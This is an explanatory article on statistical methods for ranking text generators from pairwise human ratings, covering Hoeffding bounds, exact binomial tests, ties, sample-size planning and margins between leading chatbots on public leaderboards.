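# Hoeffding bounds for ranking text generators from pairwise human ratings

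## What a ranking decision from human ratings claims

Pairwise human evaluation compares two systems that generate text, such as chatbots or translation programs. Both systems answer the same prompts, and people read the two outputs side by side and pick the better one. The evaluator then counts the picks for each system and decides whether the difference is large enough to rank one above the other. Hoeffding's inequality, a probability theorem that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, gives a rule for that decision. It limits the chance of a wrong ranking without assuming a particular distribution for the ratings.

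Suppose systems A and B answer 500 prompts, a different person judges each pair of outputs, and A wins 280 times (56 percent) to B's 220. Even if people had no preference, one system would almost certainly have led, because a fair coin tossed 500 times rarely lands on exactly 250 heads. Whether the 280 wins justify ranking A above B depends on what "A is better" means and how large a risk of error is tolerable.

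An automatic judge, meaning a metric or language model that compares outputs in place of a person, could produce 500 verdicts far more cheaply. People still do the work because human evaluation "ultimately decides research direction and deployment decisions" (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026, *Contrastive ESA*). Automatic and human verdicts can also disagree badly. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Human evaluators placed it no higher than eighth for English to Japanese, and they put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the rankings differed because the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had used automatic metrics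 as a training signal. WMT (2026) again has people evaluate the systems.

### From choices to a win rate

An item is one prompt with the outputs of the two systems, A and B, and a rating is one person's judgement of one item. In a forced choice, the person must pick one of the two outputs. Each rating counts as 1 if the person picks A's output and 0 if they pick B's. The sample mean is the average of these scores, here 280/500 = 0.56.

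A ranking decision is a claim about the win rate p, the probability that a randomly drawn rating of a randomly drawn item favours A over B. The win rate isn't observed directly, since the sample mean describes only the ratings collected. The margin, m = p − 1/2, is positive when raters favour A and negative when they favour B. A win rate of 0.56 gives a margin of 0.06, which means A has on average 12 more wins than losses per hundred ratings. The comparison is harder when the margin is closer to zero. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same two quantities, but defines p as the win rate for B and writes the margin as δ, a letter many other authors reserve for a probability of error.

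The win rate measures how often people prefer A, not how strongly. If A won 56 items narrowly and lost 44 badly, p would be the same as if every preference were mild.

When a study lets raters declare a tie and the analyst discards the ties, as Lee does, the win rate describes only the ratings in which someone had a preference. The share of ratings this excludes depends on the question. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked with two chatbots at once and then compared them. They declared a tie about 10 percent of the time when asked for an overall winner, but 65 percent of the time on trust, ethics and safety, where a win rate without ties would rest on roughly a third of the answers.

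### Preferred by whom, and on what

The win rate is an average over prompts and people, so the same two systems can have different win rates for different mixes of them. For example, A's 280 wins out of 500 could consist of 248 wins on 400 English prompts and 32 wins on 100 prompts in other languages. A would then have a win rate of 0.62 in English but only 0.32 in the other languages. If those proportions hold generally, a company whose customers write half their prompts in English faces a win rate for A of 0.47, and should choose B. Collecting more ratings in the original mix would not reveal this, because it would only make the estimate of 0.56 more precise.

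Reversals of this kind occur in practice. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes, covering 52 models and 116 languages, from Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. Grok-4 ranked in the top five using all votes, but last using only votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of the differences between groups may be due to chance, because the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, which is very few for ranking 52 models.

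Rankings also vary with the raters' age. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, the model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older. The wording of the question also affected the order, with Grok 3 ranking second when people judged task performance and reasoning, and eighth when they judged communication style.

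The people who run a study also shape the population, sometimes on purpose. For the 2025 translation comparison, Kocmi and colleagues kept the news, speech and social-media documents that a computer model predicted would be hardest to translate. They then gave human raters the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but the scores measure performance on difficult texts where systems disagree. The differences between systems would probably be smaller on everyday texts.

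Raters often select themselves. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the example of busy physicians who rate complex outputs less often than medical students with more time. If the system is meant for physicians, a win rate that comes mostly from students may be the wrong one, even if many students took part. The French government runs a public comparison website, and the paper on it, *compar:IA* (2026), lists self-selection, the mix of prompts and the user population as influences on the votes. It calls positions on the site's leaderboard "indicative rather than definitive".

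At most, 280 wins in 500 could support the claim that people like these raters, when asked this question about prompts like these, prefer A's output more often than B's. The claim that A is better goes further and needs an argument from outside the ratings, for instance that the prompts resemble those the system will receive in use.

### Certifying A, certifying B, or neither

An analyst certifies a ranking by declaring it under a rule whose probability of a false declaration is at most δ. The analyst sets this limit, called the error level, before looking at the ratings. A common choice is 0.05. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) applied Hoeffding's inequality to forced choices between text generators and set δ at 0.001.

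The rule puts a zone of uncertainty around the sample mean. The analyst certifies A if the whole zone lies above one half, and B if it lies below. If one half falls inside the zone, the comparison stays undecided. The zone is wider when the analyst demands a lower error level and narrower when there are more ratings. At an error level of 0.05, 280 wins in 500 ratings put the edge of the zone almost exactly at one half.

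An "undecided" result leaves open whether A is better, B is better or the two are equal. Suppose A had won 255 of the 500. With an error level of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a zone from about 0.45 to about 0.57, so the ratings are compatible with a population that prefers B by 55 to 45 or one that prefers A by 57 to 43. Reporting "no difference" would mean picking one value from that range without grounds. Lee states that inconclusive human evaluations "are not evidence of model equivalence". Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues call two systems in this position "indistinguishable according to the accumulated information", since further ratings may well separate them.

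To make the separate claim that the two generators are equal, the analyst would have to name a margin too small to care about, say 0.03, and then collect ratings until the whole confidence interval fits between 0.47 and 0.53. With Hoeffding's inequality and the same error level, that takes more than 2,000 ratings, even if the sample mean is exactly one half.

How often a study misses a real preference depends on its power, the probability that the rule certifies a true ranking. With 500 independent ratings and an error level of 0.05, the rule certifies A practically every time if A's true win rate is 0.65, in slightly fewer than half of studies if it is 0.56, and in about 3% if it is 0.52. The error level is the same in all three cases, but it limits only the risk of certifying a false ranking. An "undecided" result is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the margin the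 study had a good chance of detecting.

### What a concentration inequality guarantees

Under the law of large numbers, the sample mean of independent ratings approaches the win rate as the ratings accumulate, but the law gives no bound on the distance between them after, say, 500 ratings. A concentration inequality limits the probability that the sample mean lands more than a chosen distance from the win rate, for a number of ratings fixed in advance. With Hoeffding's inequality, this limit shrinks exponentially as ratings are added. We can also choose the error level first and solve for the distance, which gives the width of the zone. The probability that the sample mean lands farther than this from the win rate is at most the error level.

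The guarantee applies to the rule, not to any single result. If many analysts used the rule at an error level of 0.05, each with fresh ratings of two systems between which people truly had no preference, we would expect at most one in twenty to certify a ranking. Certifying A does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that people prefer A. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts with assumptions, made before seeing the data, about how preferences vary. Petrova and colleagues used such an analysis to estimate a 95.6 percent probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of their 28 models. That probability depends on their model's assumptions and is not equivalent to certifying a ranking at an error level of 0.044.

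Hoeffding's inequality requires independent ratings, and this is the condition that ratings most easily break. Ratings are independent if, once the win rate is known, knowing one rating does not help predict another. If a single person judged all 500 items and always chose the longer output, the 500 choices would measure that person's taste precisely but reveal almost nothing about anyone else's. Conferring among raters and repeated ratings of a handful of prompts cause the same kind of problem, because the number of ratings grows faster than the information they provide.

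Hoeffding's inequality holds for any independent scores that stay between fixed limits, here 0 and 1, even if every rater has a different probability of choosing A. The sample mean then concentrates around the average of those probabilities. Raters differ in how closely they read the outputs, and prompts differ in how clearly they separate two systems. Classical sample-size calculations assume the effect is the same for every rating, and Lee points out that human preference data violate this assumption because the effect varies from prompt to prompt. An analyst who hires strangers through a crowdsourcing site can seldom check a model of their behavior, so a guarantee that doesn't need one is attractive. But the bound has to cover the worst possible distribution, so its zone is wider, and it will leave some comparisons undecided that a method built for yes-or-no data could settle with the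 same ratings.

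## Computing a Hoeffding bound and reading the result

Let n be the number of ratings, fixed before anyone collects them, and let S be the number that favour A, so that S/n is the observed win rate. If the ratings are independent and each score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distance t > 0:

P(S/n − p ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The left side is the probability that the observed win rate exceeds the true win rate p by t or more, and the same limit applies to falling short of p by t or more. With 500 ratings, the probability of an overshoot of 0.06 or more is at most exp(−3.6), about 0.027. For an overshoot of 0.12 or more, the limit is below one in a million.

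### Why the inequality holds

The proof shows where independence matters and where the bound loses precision. For any positive number λ, S − np ≥ nt is the same event as exp(λ(S − np)) ≥ exp(λnt), because the exponential function is increasing. The new form is useful because an exponential is never negative and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials.

Markov's inequality says that the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a positive level c is at most its average divided by c. For example, a nonnegative quantity that averages 3 can't reach 30 more than a tenth of the time, since that would push the average above 3. Applying the inequality to exp(λ(S − np)) with c = exp(λnt) shows that the probability of the overshoot is at most E[exp(λ(S − np))] / exp(λnt), where E is the average over all possible samples. The exponential is a product with one factor for each rating,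 and when the ratings are independent, the average of this product equals the product of the factors' averages. This is the only step in the proof that uses independence.

Hoeffding's lemma limits the size of each factor. For a score X between 0 and 1 with expected value μ,

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²/8)

The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove this by treating the logarithm of the left side as a function of λ. The function and its slope are both zero at λ = 0, so a bound on its curvature also bounds the function. The curvature equals the variance of X under a reweighted distribution that gives high scores more weight. The reweighted scores still lie between 0 and 1, so none is more than 1/2 from the midpoint and the variance is at most 1/4. The function is therefore at most λ²/8.

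*Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) proves the lemma differently. Between 0 and 1, the exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Averaging the line instead of the curve gives the average exponential of a score that has the same mean but takes only the values 0 and 1. Forced choices are therefore the worst case for the lemma, because no other scores on this scale with the same mean are as spread out.

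Multiplying the n factors gives an upper bound of exp(nλ²/8 − λnt) on the probability of an overshoot. The bound holds for every positive λ, so we can pick the value that makes it smallest, which is λ = 4t. The exponent is then 2nt² − 4nt², or −2nt².

### The decision rule, applied to 280 wins in 500

To turn the inequality into a rule, set its right side equal to the error level δ and solve for t:

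t = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The analyst certifies A if S/n − t is greater than 1/2. If p is really 1/2 or lower, this can happen only when the observed win rate exceeds p by more than t, and the probability of that is at most δ.

For 280 wins in 500 at an error level of 0.05, ln(20) is 2.996, so t is √(2.996/1000), or about 0.055. Subtracting this from the win rate of 0.56 leaves 0.505, which is above 0.5, so the analyst certifies A. At an error level of 0.01, t rises to 0.068 and the lower limit falls to 0.492, so the comparison stays undecided. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues use the same formula for t, and at their error level of 0.001 A would have needed 292 wins.

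This calculation assumes that the analyst planned to test only whether A is better, as a company might if it will replace its current system only when the new one wins. An analyst who would have certified B if B had led is testing both directions. If people have no preference, certifying either system is an error, and the two error probabilities add up to as much as 2δ. Allowing each direction an error probability of δ/2 keeps the total to at most δ and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) in the formula. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) uses this two-sided form to measure how often a language model's scores agree with a set of reference preferences. Agreement on 720 of 1,000 pairs gives a range from 0.677 to 0.763 at an error level of 0.05.

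If we test both directions, the half-width for our 500 ratings is 0.061 and the lower limit is 0.4993, so A is one win short of a lower limit above 0.5. The choice between testing one direction and two decides the result here, so the analyst has to make it before seeing which generator leads.

The doubling matters only when the win rate is exactly one half. If people prefer A even slightly, certifying A is correct and only certifying B is an error, so the probability of a false ranking is at most δ even without the doubling. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues allow the full 0.001 in each direction. At a fixed number of ratings, their rule has an error probability of at most 0.002 for two equally preferred systems and 0.001 for any others. Checking the rule after every new rating raises these figures and requires a wider bound.

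The table gives the number of wins in 500 that certifies A under each version of the rule. The last column is for the exact binomial test.

| Error level | Directions tested | Half-width t | Wins needed with Hoeffding | Wins needed with the exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | one | 0.055 | 278 | 269 |
| 0.05 | both | 0.061 | 281 | 273 |
| 0.01 | one | 0.068 | 284 | 277 |
| 0.01 | both | 0.073 | 287 | 280 |

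### When to prefer the exact binomial test

If people have no preference, the number of wins in 500 independent forced choices follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 500 tosses of a fair coin. Adding the exact probabilities of 280 through 500 wins gives about 0.004, compared with Hoeffding's bound of 0.027. With this exact test, the analyst can certify A at an error level of 0.01, even when testing both directions.

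Almost all of this gap comes from Markov's inequality. If we skip Hoeffding's lemma and use the true average of the exponential for a fair coin, the limit falls only from 0.0273 to 0.0271. Markov's inequality is loose because it treats every sample past the threshold as if it were exactly at the threshold. For a normal distribution, a sharper argument in *High-Dimensional Statistics* multiplies the same exponential by 1/(z√(2π)), where z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. In our example, z is 2.68 and the factor is about 0.15, which reduces the limit from 0.027 to 0.004. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), no one improved Hoeffding's inequalities until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted "certain missing factors".

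For forced choices and a number of ratings fixed in advance, the exact test is a better rule than Hoeffding's inequality. Any statistics package includes it, and it requires the same independence. It also remains valid when raters and prompts differ. Hoeffding proved in 1956 that if the ratings have unequal probabilities of favouring A that average one half, a count well above n/2 is no more likely than with a fair coin. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for rough calculations by hand, because its formula shows how n, t and δ trade off. It also applies to scores other than 0 and 1, for which the binomial distribution is wrong.

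When every rater picks A, the simpler formula needs more ratings than the exact test. The observed win rate is 1, so the rule certifies A only if t is below 1/2, which requires more than 2 ln(1/δ) ratings. Under the exact test, n unanimous ratings for A have probability 1/2ⁿ if people have no preference.

| Error level (one direction) | Fewest unanimous ratings with Hoeffding | Fewest with the exact test |
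|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 19 | 14 |

Hoeffding's bound requires a minimum number of ratings, however much better one system is. An evaluator who collects eight ratings, each from a different person on a different prompt, can't show at the 0.01 level that one system is better, even if all eight people prefer it.

### Graded scores and bounds that use the variance

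*High-Dimensional Statistics* points out that Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance of the scores, although scores that vary little ought to give a tighter bound. The formula for t is the normal-style bound, σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), with the standard deviation σ set to 1/2, the largest value possible on a scale from 0 to 1.

Hoeffding's bound allows for the maximum variance, 1/4, which is almost the true value for forced choices near a tie. A forced choice with win rate p has variance p(1 − p), or 1/4 − m², where m is the margin p − 1/2. At a win rate of 0.56, the variance is 0.2464, only 1.4 percent below the maximum, so knowing it exactly would narrow the zone by less than 1 percent. At a win rate of 0.60, it would narrow the zone by about 2 percent.

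An analyst who has to estimate the variance from the ratings can even get a wider interval than Hoeffding's. The "empirical Bernstein" interval of Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil uses the sample variance and adds a term to cover the risk of a bad estimate. For the 280 wins in 500, with both directions tested at 0.05, its half-width is 0.086, compared with 0.061 for Hoeffding's.

In simulations, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, found that betting intervals, a newer method, were much tighter than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and, before each rating, bets at even odds that it will favour A. If people have no preference, the game is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar. By Markov's inequality, the chance of finishing with 20 dollars or more is then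 at most 1/20. If the gambler does finish with that much, the analyst can reject "no preference" at an error level of 0.05. To build an interval, the analyst runs such a game against every possible value of the mean and keeps the values against which the gambler finished with less than 20 dollars.

Suppose the gambler stakes 12 percent of current wealth on every rating. Each win for A multiplies the wealth by 1.12 and each loss multiplies it by 0.88, so 280 wins and 220 losses turn one dollar into about 37. No other constant stake would have earned more on these ratings. This is enough at the 0.05 level but far short of the 100 dollars needed at 0.01, so the gambler reaches the same verdicts as Hoeffding's rule. The two methods are related: *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's interval is a special case of the betting method.

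Suppose instead that raters give both outputs graded scores from 1 to 5, and the analyst subtracts B's score from A's. The differences can run from −4 to 4, and in this example they average 0.4 points in A's favour, with a standard deviation of 1.2. To apply Hoeffding's inequality, the analyst adds 4 to each difference and divides by 8, which puts every value between 0 and 1. "No difference" is then 0.5, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.15, less than a third of the maximum that Hoeffding's bound allows for.

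With one direction tested at 0.05, the number of items at which this mean would clear the bound depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Items needed | Guarantee at this sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 600 | yes |
| Maurer–Pontil empirical Bernstein | about 320 | yes |
| Normal approximation | 25 | no |

These are break-even figures. If the true difference is 0.4 points, the observed difference will be smaller about half the time, so a sensible plan includes more items.

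Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive an empirical Bernstein interval whose half-width, as the sample grows, approaches the normal-style bound with the true standard deviation in place of 1/2. If that limit already held for small samples, 54 items would be enough in the example, but the real number is higher because the variance has to be estimated from the scores. Their betting intervals did better still, especially on scores that cluster tightly around an off-centre mean, such as when nearly every output gets a similar low score. A gambler can bet more on such scores because no single one is likely to cause a large loss.

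The normal approximation requires only 25 items because it assumes that the sample shows how variable the scores are. This is risky for text generators that usually do well and occasionally fail badly. If one output in a hundred fails badly, 78 percent of studies with 25 items will contain no such failures, and both the mean and the standard deviation will look better than they should. Hoeffding's bound allows for these failures even when none appear in the sample, which is much of the reason it requires more items.

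The required number of scores also grows with the square of the scale's range, according to the general formula Li gives. If the analyst had decided in advance to count any difference beyond 2 points as exactly 2, the range would halve and the 600 items would fall to 150, provided the mean stayed at 0.4. However, clipping scores this way changes what the study measures, because a disastrous output then counts no more than a poor one. The analyst also can't choose the limits after looking at the data, because the bound must cover scores that could have occurred but didn't.

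A mean difference also supports a different claim from a win rate, and the two can rank a pair of generators in opposite orders. If A is one point better than B on 60 items and two points worse on 40, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons but scores 0.2 points lower on average.

### Counting ties

When raters may declare a tie, the analyst can score it as one half or drop it. Either way, the system with more wins than losses is ahead, but the two methods differ in the size of the reported preference and in how easily the rule certifies it.

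Suppose 500 ratings contain 190 wins for A, 130 losses and 180 ties. Scoring each tie as one half gives A 190 + 90 = 280 points out of 500, or 0.56 as before. The scores still lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and gives an upper bound of 0.027 on the probability of a lead this large. Dropping the ties leaves 190 wins in 320 ratings, or 0.594, and lowers the bound to 0.0036. At an error level of 0.01, an analyst would therefore certify A only after dropping the ties.

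Dropping ties lowers the Hoeffding bound. The exponent in the inequality has magnitude (wins − losses)²/(2n), and removing ties reduces n without changing the numerator. Scoring ties as one half reduces the variance of the scores, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the variance. Without ties, the data are plain forced choices, for which the bound is much less loose. If the original ratings were independent, the remaining ones are too.

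Dropping ties narrows the claim. In the example, people who had a preference chose A 59 percent of the time, but a reader could easily take this to mean that 59 percent of all people prefer A, when the figure is 38 percent. The gap grows with the share of ties. A clear report would give the counts for A, B and ties. The analyst has to choose how to handle ties before the ratings come in, because trying both methods and keeping the better result makes a chance finding more likely.

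*Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) keeps ties as a separate category and estimates the rates of wins, draws and losses. It then calculates the probability that the win rate exceeds the loss rate. If the analyst starts by treating all combinations of the three rates as equally plausible, the number of draws does not affect that probability. The conclusion about which generator people prefer is therefore much the same as if ties were dropped, but the estimated draw rate still shows how often people saw no difference.

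When raters must choose one of two outputs, those who see no difference have to guess. If they guess evenly, the expected win rate is the same as when each tie counts as one half, but the guesses add noise that a tie option would avoid. If raters tend to pick the output on the left, the guesses also add bias unless the study shuffles the positions.

### Drawing items from a fixed test set

Evaluators often draw prompts at random from a finite test set without repeats. These draws aren't independent, because each one changes which prompts remain, but the bound still holds. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the average of any convex function of the sum, such as the exponential in the proof, is no larger for draws without repeats than for draws that allow them. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and p becomes the win rate on that test set.

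Sampling without repeats should give more certainty, since someone who has seen half of a finite list has only half left to guess about. Serfling (1974) proved a sharper inequality that accounts for this by multiplying the half-width by √(1 − (n − 1)/N), where N is the size of the list. If our 500 items came from a test set of 1,000, the half-width at an error level of 0.01 would fall from 0.068 to 0.048, and 280 wins would be enough to certify A.

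However, Serfling's inequality assumes a fixed list of numbers, and a prompt's rating can change with the rater. With one rating per item, the sharper bound supports a claim about the 1,000 verdicts these particular raters would have given, but we can infer little from it about other raters. If the evaluators covered all 1,000 prompts, the half-width would shrink almost to nothing, although a new group of raters could still produce a different result. For a claim about people in general, the ordinary Hoeffding bound is safer because it accounts for the randomness in choosing both raters and prompts.

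### Why 1 − δ is not the probability that A is better

Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues write that their rule reaches a decision about the better model "with 0.999 probability". The 0.999 applies to the rule, not to the chance that a certified model is better. That chance also depends on how many of the systems tested were really better.

Suppose a developer tests 100 small changes to a chatbot, each with 500 forced choices, using the one-sided exact test at an error level of 0.05. If 90 of the changes make no difference and 10 raise the win rate to 0.56, then on average between four and five of the useless changes and between eight and nine of the good ones will pass. About a third of the changes that pass are therefore useless, even though each useless change has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

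For 280 wins in 500 forced choices, the Bayesian method of Deriu and colleagues gives a probability of about 0.996 that people prefer A, if the analyst starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally plausible. That assumption is far too optimistic for a developer who knows that nine in ten changes make no difference, so the 280 wins are weaker evidence of an improvement than 0.996 suggests.

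## How the difficulty of a comparison sets the number of ratings

To plan a study, the analyst starts with a margin and calculates how many ratings are needed to certify it. A few hundred ratings can establish a win rate of 0.60, but a win rate of 0.52 takes thousands.

### From a margin to a number of ratings

Suppose A's true win rate is 1/2 + m, and the observed win rate lands exactly there. The one-sided rule certifies A if the half-width t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is smaller than m. Solving for n gives

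n > ln(1/δ) / (2m²)

For a margin of 0.06 and an error level of 0.05, the bound gives 417 ratings. However, a study of this size misses the preference about half the time, because the observed win rate falls below the true one about that often.

A study that should rarely miss needs room for bad luck. The rule fails to certify A only if the observed win rate falls short of the true one by at least m − t. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a miss is at most exp(−2n(m − t)²). To keep this at or below some level β, which means a power of at least 1 − β, the distance m − t must be at least √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). The margin then has to cover two distances, one that guards against a false ranking and one that guards against a miss:

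m ≥ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(1/β)/(2n))

Solving for n gives the planning formula:

n ≥ (√ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β))² / (2m²)

With a margin of 0.06, guaranteeing 90 percent power raises the number of ratings needed from 417 to 1,466. An analyst who tests both directions replaces δ with δ/2.

Lee instead plans with the normal approximation, n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)²/(4m²), where z₁ and z₂ are the distances, in standard deviations, needed to limit the two errors. For a two-sided error level of 0.05 and a power of 90 percent, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 1.28, so n is about 2.63/m². The Hoeffding formula gives 5.91/m² under the same conditions.

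| Margin | Win rate | Hoeffding, break-even | Hoeffding, 90% power guaranteed | Normal approximation, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 184 | 591 | 263 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 738 | 2,364 | about 1,050 |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 4,611 | 14,775 | about 6,570 |

The last two columns differ by a factor of more than two because the Hoeffding formula uses a stricter rule for certifying A than forced choices require, and a loose bound on the risk of a miss. In practice, the Hoeffding rule reaches 90 percent power at about 4/m² ratings. With a margin of 0.10 and the full 591 ratings, its power is nearly 99 percent.

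For forced choices, an analyst using the exact binomial test can plan for 2.63/m² ratings, since that test needs nearly the same number as the normal approximation. The larger Hoeffding number is for analysts who want guaranteed power without relying on an approximation, or who use graded scores whose variance they can't predict. Both numbers assume independent ratings.

### Why a small margin costs more than a strict error level

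The margin is squared in both formulas, so halving it quadruples the number of ratings needed. This is because the confidence interval around the sample mean narrows only with the square root of the number of ratings.

The same square-root law appears when human raters judge each output separately as adequate or inadequate. In *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) calculated the smallest difference between two systems' adequacy rates that such ratings can detect. This difference, also a break-even figure, was 0.043 with 1,000 ratings and 0.019 with 5,000, so five times as many ratings reduced it by a little more than half.

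Making the error level stricter adds relatively few ratings because Hoeffding's limit shrinks exponentially as ratings accumulate. At a margin of 0.05, every additional 461 ratings divide the break-even error level by ten. In the two-sided planning formula with 90 percent power, lowering the error level from 0.05 to 0.01 adds 23 percent to the number of ratings, and lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 adds 55 percent.

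Any test needs a number of ratings at least proportional to 1/m², where m is the margin. Lee measures the information in a forced choice by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the rate at which evidence builds up against "no preference" when the preference is real. For margins up to 0.25, one rating contributes at most 9m²/4. Lee shows that the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss must add up to at least half of exp(−K), where K is the total information. If the margin is 0.05 and the two probabilities may add up to at most 0.15, any test needs at least 214 ratings, even if the analyst knows in advance that the margin is either 0 or exactly 0.05. At a margin of 0.02, the minimum is more than 1,300.

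In *An Empirical Study on the Number of Items in Human Evaluation*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2024) found that resampling methods can help a study reach significant results when each evaluator judges only a few items. This finding concerns the load on each evaluator. Resampling reuses ratings and adds none, so the total number of ratings must still be large enough for the margin between the generators.

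### How large the margins are

Lee measured margins in two collections of human votes. One came from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, where visitors type their own prompts. The other came from MT-Bench, a benchmark with fixed prompts and structured tasks. Lee dropped ties and, for Chatbot Arena, kept only the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 remaining votes.

| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
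|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Ratings needed at the median margin | 26 | 32 |
| Pairs with a margin of at most 0.10 | 6 | 3 |
| Median margin among those pairs | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Ratings needed at that margin | 506 | 1,878 |

Most of these comparisons were easy. At a margin of 0.321, one model wins 82 percent of the votes, and a few dozen ratings are enough. Near-tied comparisons need twenty to sixty times as many. The totals of 506 and 1,878 ratings exclude ties. Ties made up a median of 21 percent of the votes in Chatbot Arena's near-tied comparisons, so an evaluator who allows ties would have to collect about 640 votes to get 506 that express a preference.

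The figures for near-ties are based on only six pairs and three pairs. Lee resampled the pairs to estimate how much the results might vary. For Chatbot Arena, the 10th-percentile margin had a 95 percent interval from 0.057 to 0.186, which corresponds to a range from about 810 ratings down to 76. For MT-Bench, the interval was from 0.007 to 0.230, which corresponds to a range from more than 50,000 ratings down to 50.

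The 34 pairs are not a random sample of comparisons either. Lee suggests that pairs with a clear winner attracted more votes and so passed the threshold of 200. The site's rules also affected which models were paired. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the organisers first matched models by their presumed ranking and favoured pairings they expected to be strong, then switched to drawing pairs uniformly. Both collections come from work published in 2023, when a visitor could easily be shown one good model and one poor one.

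Code generation had a higher share of near-ties. In votes from BigCodeArena, a site where people can run the code before judging it, Lee found margins of at most 0.10 in 27 of 66 pairs. But some of these pairs had as few as ten votes. With ten votes, the observed win rate has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so chance alone moves many pairs into or out of the near-tie group.

### Margins between current leading systems

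The best current models are usually nearly tied. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) drew on 9.2 million votes for 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520, and Claude Opus 4.7, in tenth place, had 1,501. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that the leaderboard's coding scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the gap between two models' scores to calculate the chance that one beats the other. On Arena's scale, a lead of g points corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)).

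The table converts the gaps into margins. The lower two rows use a mid-November version of the leaderboard in which Arena counted only votes with a winner, so these rows are closer to forced choices.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Implied margin | Ratings for 90% power (2.63/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second, all votes | 7 | 0.010 | about 26,000 |
| First and tenth, all votes | 26 | 0.037 | about 1,900 |
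| First and second, ties excluded | 3 | 0.004 | about 140,000 |
| First and tenth, ties excluded | 36 | 0.052 | about 1,000 |

These margins are rough. A model's score reflects its results against all its opponents, so the implied win rate between two models doesn't come only from their direct encounters. Arena's default scores also adjust for the style of the answers. In the version without ties, the uncertainty is 13 points for the first model's score and 6 points for the tenth's. Their gap is plausibly between about 22 and 50 points, which puts the number of ratings between roughly 500 and 2,700. The gap of 3 points between the first two models is well within the uncertainty, so the scores don't show which of them people prefer.

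An evaluator who compares two systems from the current top ten should expect a margin of 0.05 or less, so the median of 0.321 in Lee's data would be a misleading guide. Petrova and colleagues found the same crowding with a different group of raters. Below their top two models, the intervals overlapped closely, and the team could not separate many of the lower-ranked models.

A public site can collect many votes and still have too few to measure a given pair well. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) used a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes on 52 models. Narrowing the analysis to the five models with the most data left 3,325 votes, or about 330 for each of the ten possible pairs. With 330 ratings, a study has 90 percent power only if the margin is at least about 0.09. Within each category of prompts, no model consistently beat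 another.

### Planning a study, with or without a pilot

A plan should start from the smallest margin that matters. Suppose a company would replace its chatbot only if at least 55 percent of choices favoured the new one, because switching costs money. The smallest useful margin is 0.05, and the study needs about 1,050 ratings. If the true margin is larger, the power will be higher than 90 percent. If it is smaller, the study may well end undecided, but the company would not have switched anyway.

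An evaluator with a fixed number of ratings, n, can solve the formula for the margin instead. The smallest margin that the exact test detects with 90 percent power is about √(2.63/n), which is 0.073 for 500 ratings and 0.115 for 200. Lee recommends reporting this margin next to the win rate.

Lee's procedure starts with a pilot, a small first study with 30 to 100 ratings. The evaluator substitutes the pilot's margin for m in 2.63/m² and checks whether that many ratings is affordable. In Lee's example, a pilot with 50 ratings gives a win rate of 0.56, so the margin is 0.06 and the study needs 731 ratings.

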